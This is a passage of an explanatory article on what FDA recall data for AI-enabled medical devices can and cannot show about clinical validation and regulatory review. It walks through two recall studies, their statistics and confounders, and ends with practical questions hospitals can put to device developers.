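The same staff also help to classify recalls and track injuries, so problems could show up first in that work. The centre posted 110 recall communications in 2025, more than the year before. The increase is not necessarily reassuring, because the centre had also extended its early alerts about possible high-risk recalls to all types of device, which alone could have raised the number.

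A better test would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat. A second team could review a random sample of files from before and after the cuts, without knowing the first decision or the date, and count the serious problems that the first team had missed.

### What recalls can show

Researchers have instead used recalls, in which a company corrects a product already in use or takes it back. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Of those events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices.

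The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and the recalled devices averaged three recalls each. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and another 3.1% did over the next two years. The first year was still the riskiest, but recent growth in the number of cleared devices inflates the 43.4%, because a device that the FDA cleared in early 2024 could only have had an early recall.

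Lee and colleagues also compared devices with and without reported clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their data. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.7. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 10% of the others were. The comparison allowed for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty.

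*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation to the end of August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them.

| Clinical study, according to FDA documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Explicitly none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

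The raw difference is threefold, but it became much smaller and less certain when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. They report hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups. For devices whose documents didn't state whether there was a study, the ratio was 1.39, meaning the recall rate at any given time was 39% higher than for devices with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could be anywhere from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Ren and colleagues still call this an increased risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

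The adjusted results were similar for devices that explicitly had no study. For a typical radiology product that combines software with equipment and has no reported problems, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely.

#### Why the gap may not come from the studies

Equipment faults are one likely reason for the smaller difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, but 2.1% of those that were software alone. A scanner can have a faulty cable, which no test of its AI would reveal.

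A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose clinical studies have no effect on recalls, and 12% of products with equipment and 2% of the others get recalled. Suppose also that 60% of the products without a study include equipment, compared with 10% of those with a study. The recall rates would then be

$$0.6 \times 12\% + 0.4 \times 2\% = 8\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 12\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 3\%$$

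That is close to the real gap in the table, even though the studies had no effect. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for whether a product included equipment, so their ratio of 2.8 could partly reflect that difference.

But Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model included reports of malfunctions and other problems after sale. If weak testing leads to malfunctions, and malfunctions lead to recalls, then holding malfunctions constant hides part of the harm from weak testing. Their method is also designed to pull uncertain effects towards zero. On the other hand, a company that skips clinical studies may be careless in other ways that cause recalls. The true effect could be anywhere from none to substantial.

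#### Why recalls say little about the review

Even a firm link between studies and recalls wouldn't show how well the FDA reviews devices. A recall happens only if somebody notices a problem. If a scan tool misses a bleed and a radiologist finds it an hour later, the staff may never report the tool's error. Popular products have more users to notice faults, which may partly explain why publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study, accounted for 92% of the recalls.

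A recall can also be a sign that a company monitors its product closely and catches faults early. Another company may quietly fix the same fault in a software update, which Lee and colleagues would not have counted unless the company labelled it a recall. Many recalls have nothing to do with the model. The records also don't show which devices the FDA turned away or made safer before sale, although a good review has most of its effect in these ways.

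Recalls are also hard to count. The two teams' lists differed by only 47 devices, but one team found 60 recalled devices and the other 43, probably because they matched products to recalls in different ways. Incident reports were also incomplete. Ren and colleagues searched an American database and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing about 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Europe has no public list of AI devices with a CE mark, so nobody can easily repeat these studies for European reviews.

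### What a non-specialist can check about a clinical study

Anyone can check the FDA's public summary of a device to see whether the company reported a clinical study. The recall figures are a modest reason to prefer a device with a reported study. They also suggest treating a summary that doesn't state whether there was a study like one that says there was none, since companies recalled devices in these two groups at nearly the same rate.

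However, hospitals should not accept a device just because it has been studied. If they start requiring a study, companies will have a reason to run the cheapest one that counts, and many existing studies are already hard to judge. Windecker and colleagues found that 259 of the 505 reported studies (51%) didn't state their design. Another 193 were retrospective, meaning the company used data from past patients. Forty-one followed new patients without randomly assigning them to groups, and 12 were randomised trials.

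A retrospective study can be a sound test of whether a scan tool finds bleeds, but it can't show that patients do better when the hospital uses the tool, because the tool didn't change anyone's care during the study. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence of patient benefit for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 to a registered clinical trial, and only three of those trials had a main measure that matters to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

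The claim in their title that only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes" is too strong. They found the trials through links on the FDA's own summary pages, so they could have missed trials that hospitals ran later or that a company didn't mention. Their search of published papers may also have missed some, and they acknowledge that the FDA has unpublished information. But a hospital can't rely on evidence it hasn't seen, and even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be about 2% of devices.

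The chair should ask the developer for the full study report and ask the same questions about it as about any other test result. For a clinical study, the chair should also ask who paid for it, whether anyone registered its plan beforehand, and whether it measured the tool's accuracy, the time to treatment or what happened to patients.

If the answers show that the study tested the wrong version of the device or used the wrong scanners, the chair can set the study aside without further help. If the answers look right, the neuroradiologists and the statistician still need to examine the study, because an outcome can look sensible and still be the wrong one, as with the billing codes used to develop Epic's sepsis model.

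Clinical staff can also look for problems with how people use the tool, which an accuracy study would miss. Such problems were the most common kind reported among the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, affecting 12 of them. Before the hospital switches the tool on, a few night-shift radiologists could try it on old scans, with the usual interruptions, while a colleague notes which alerts they overlook or misread.
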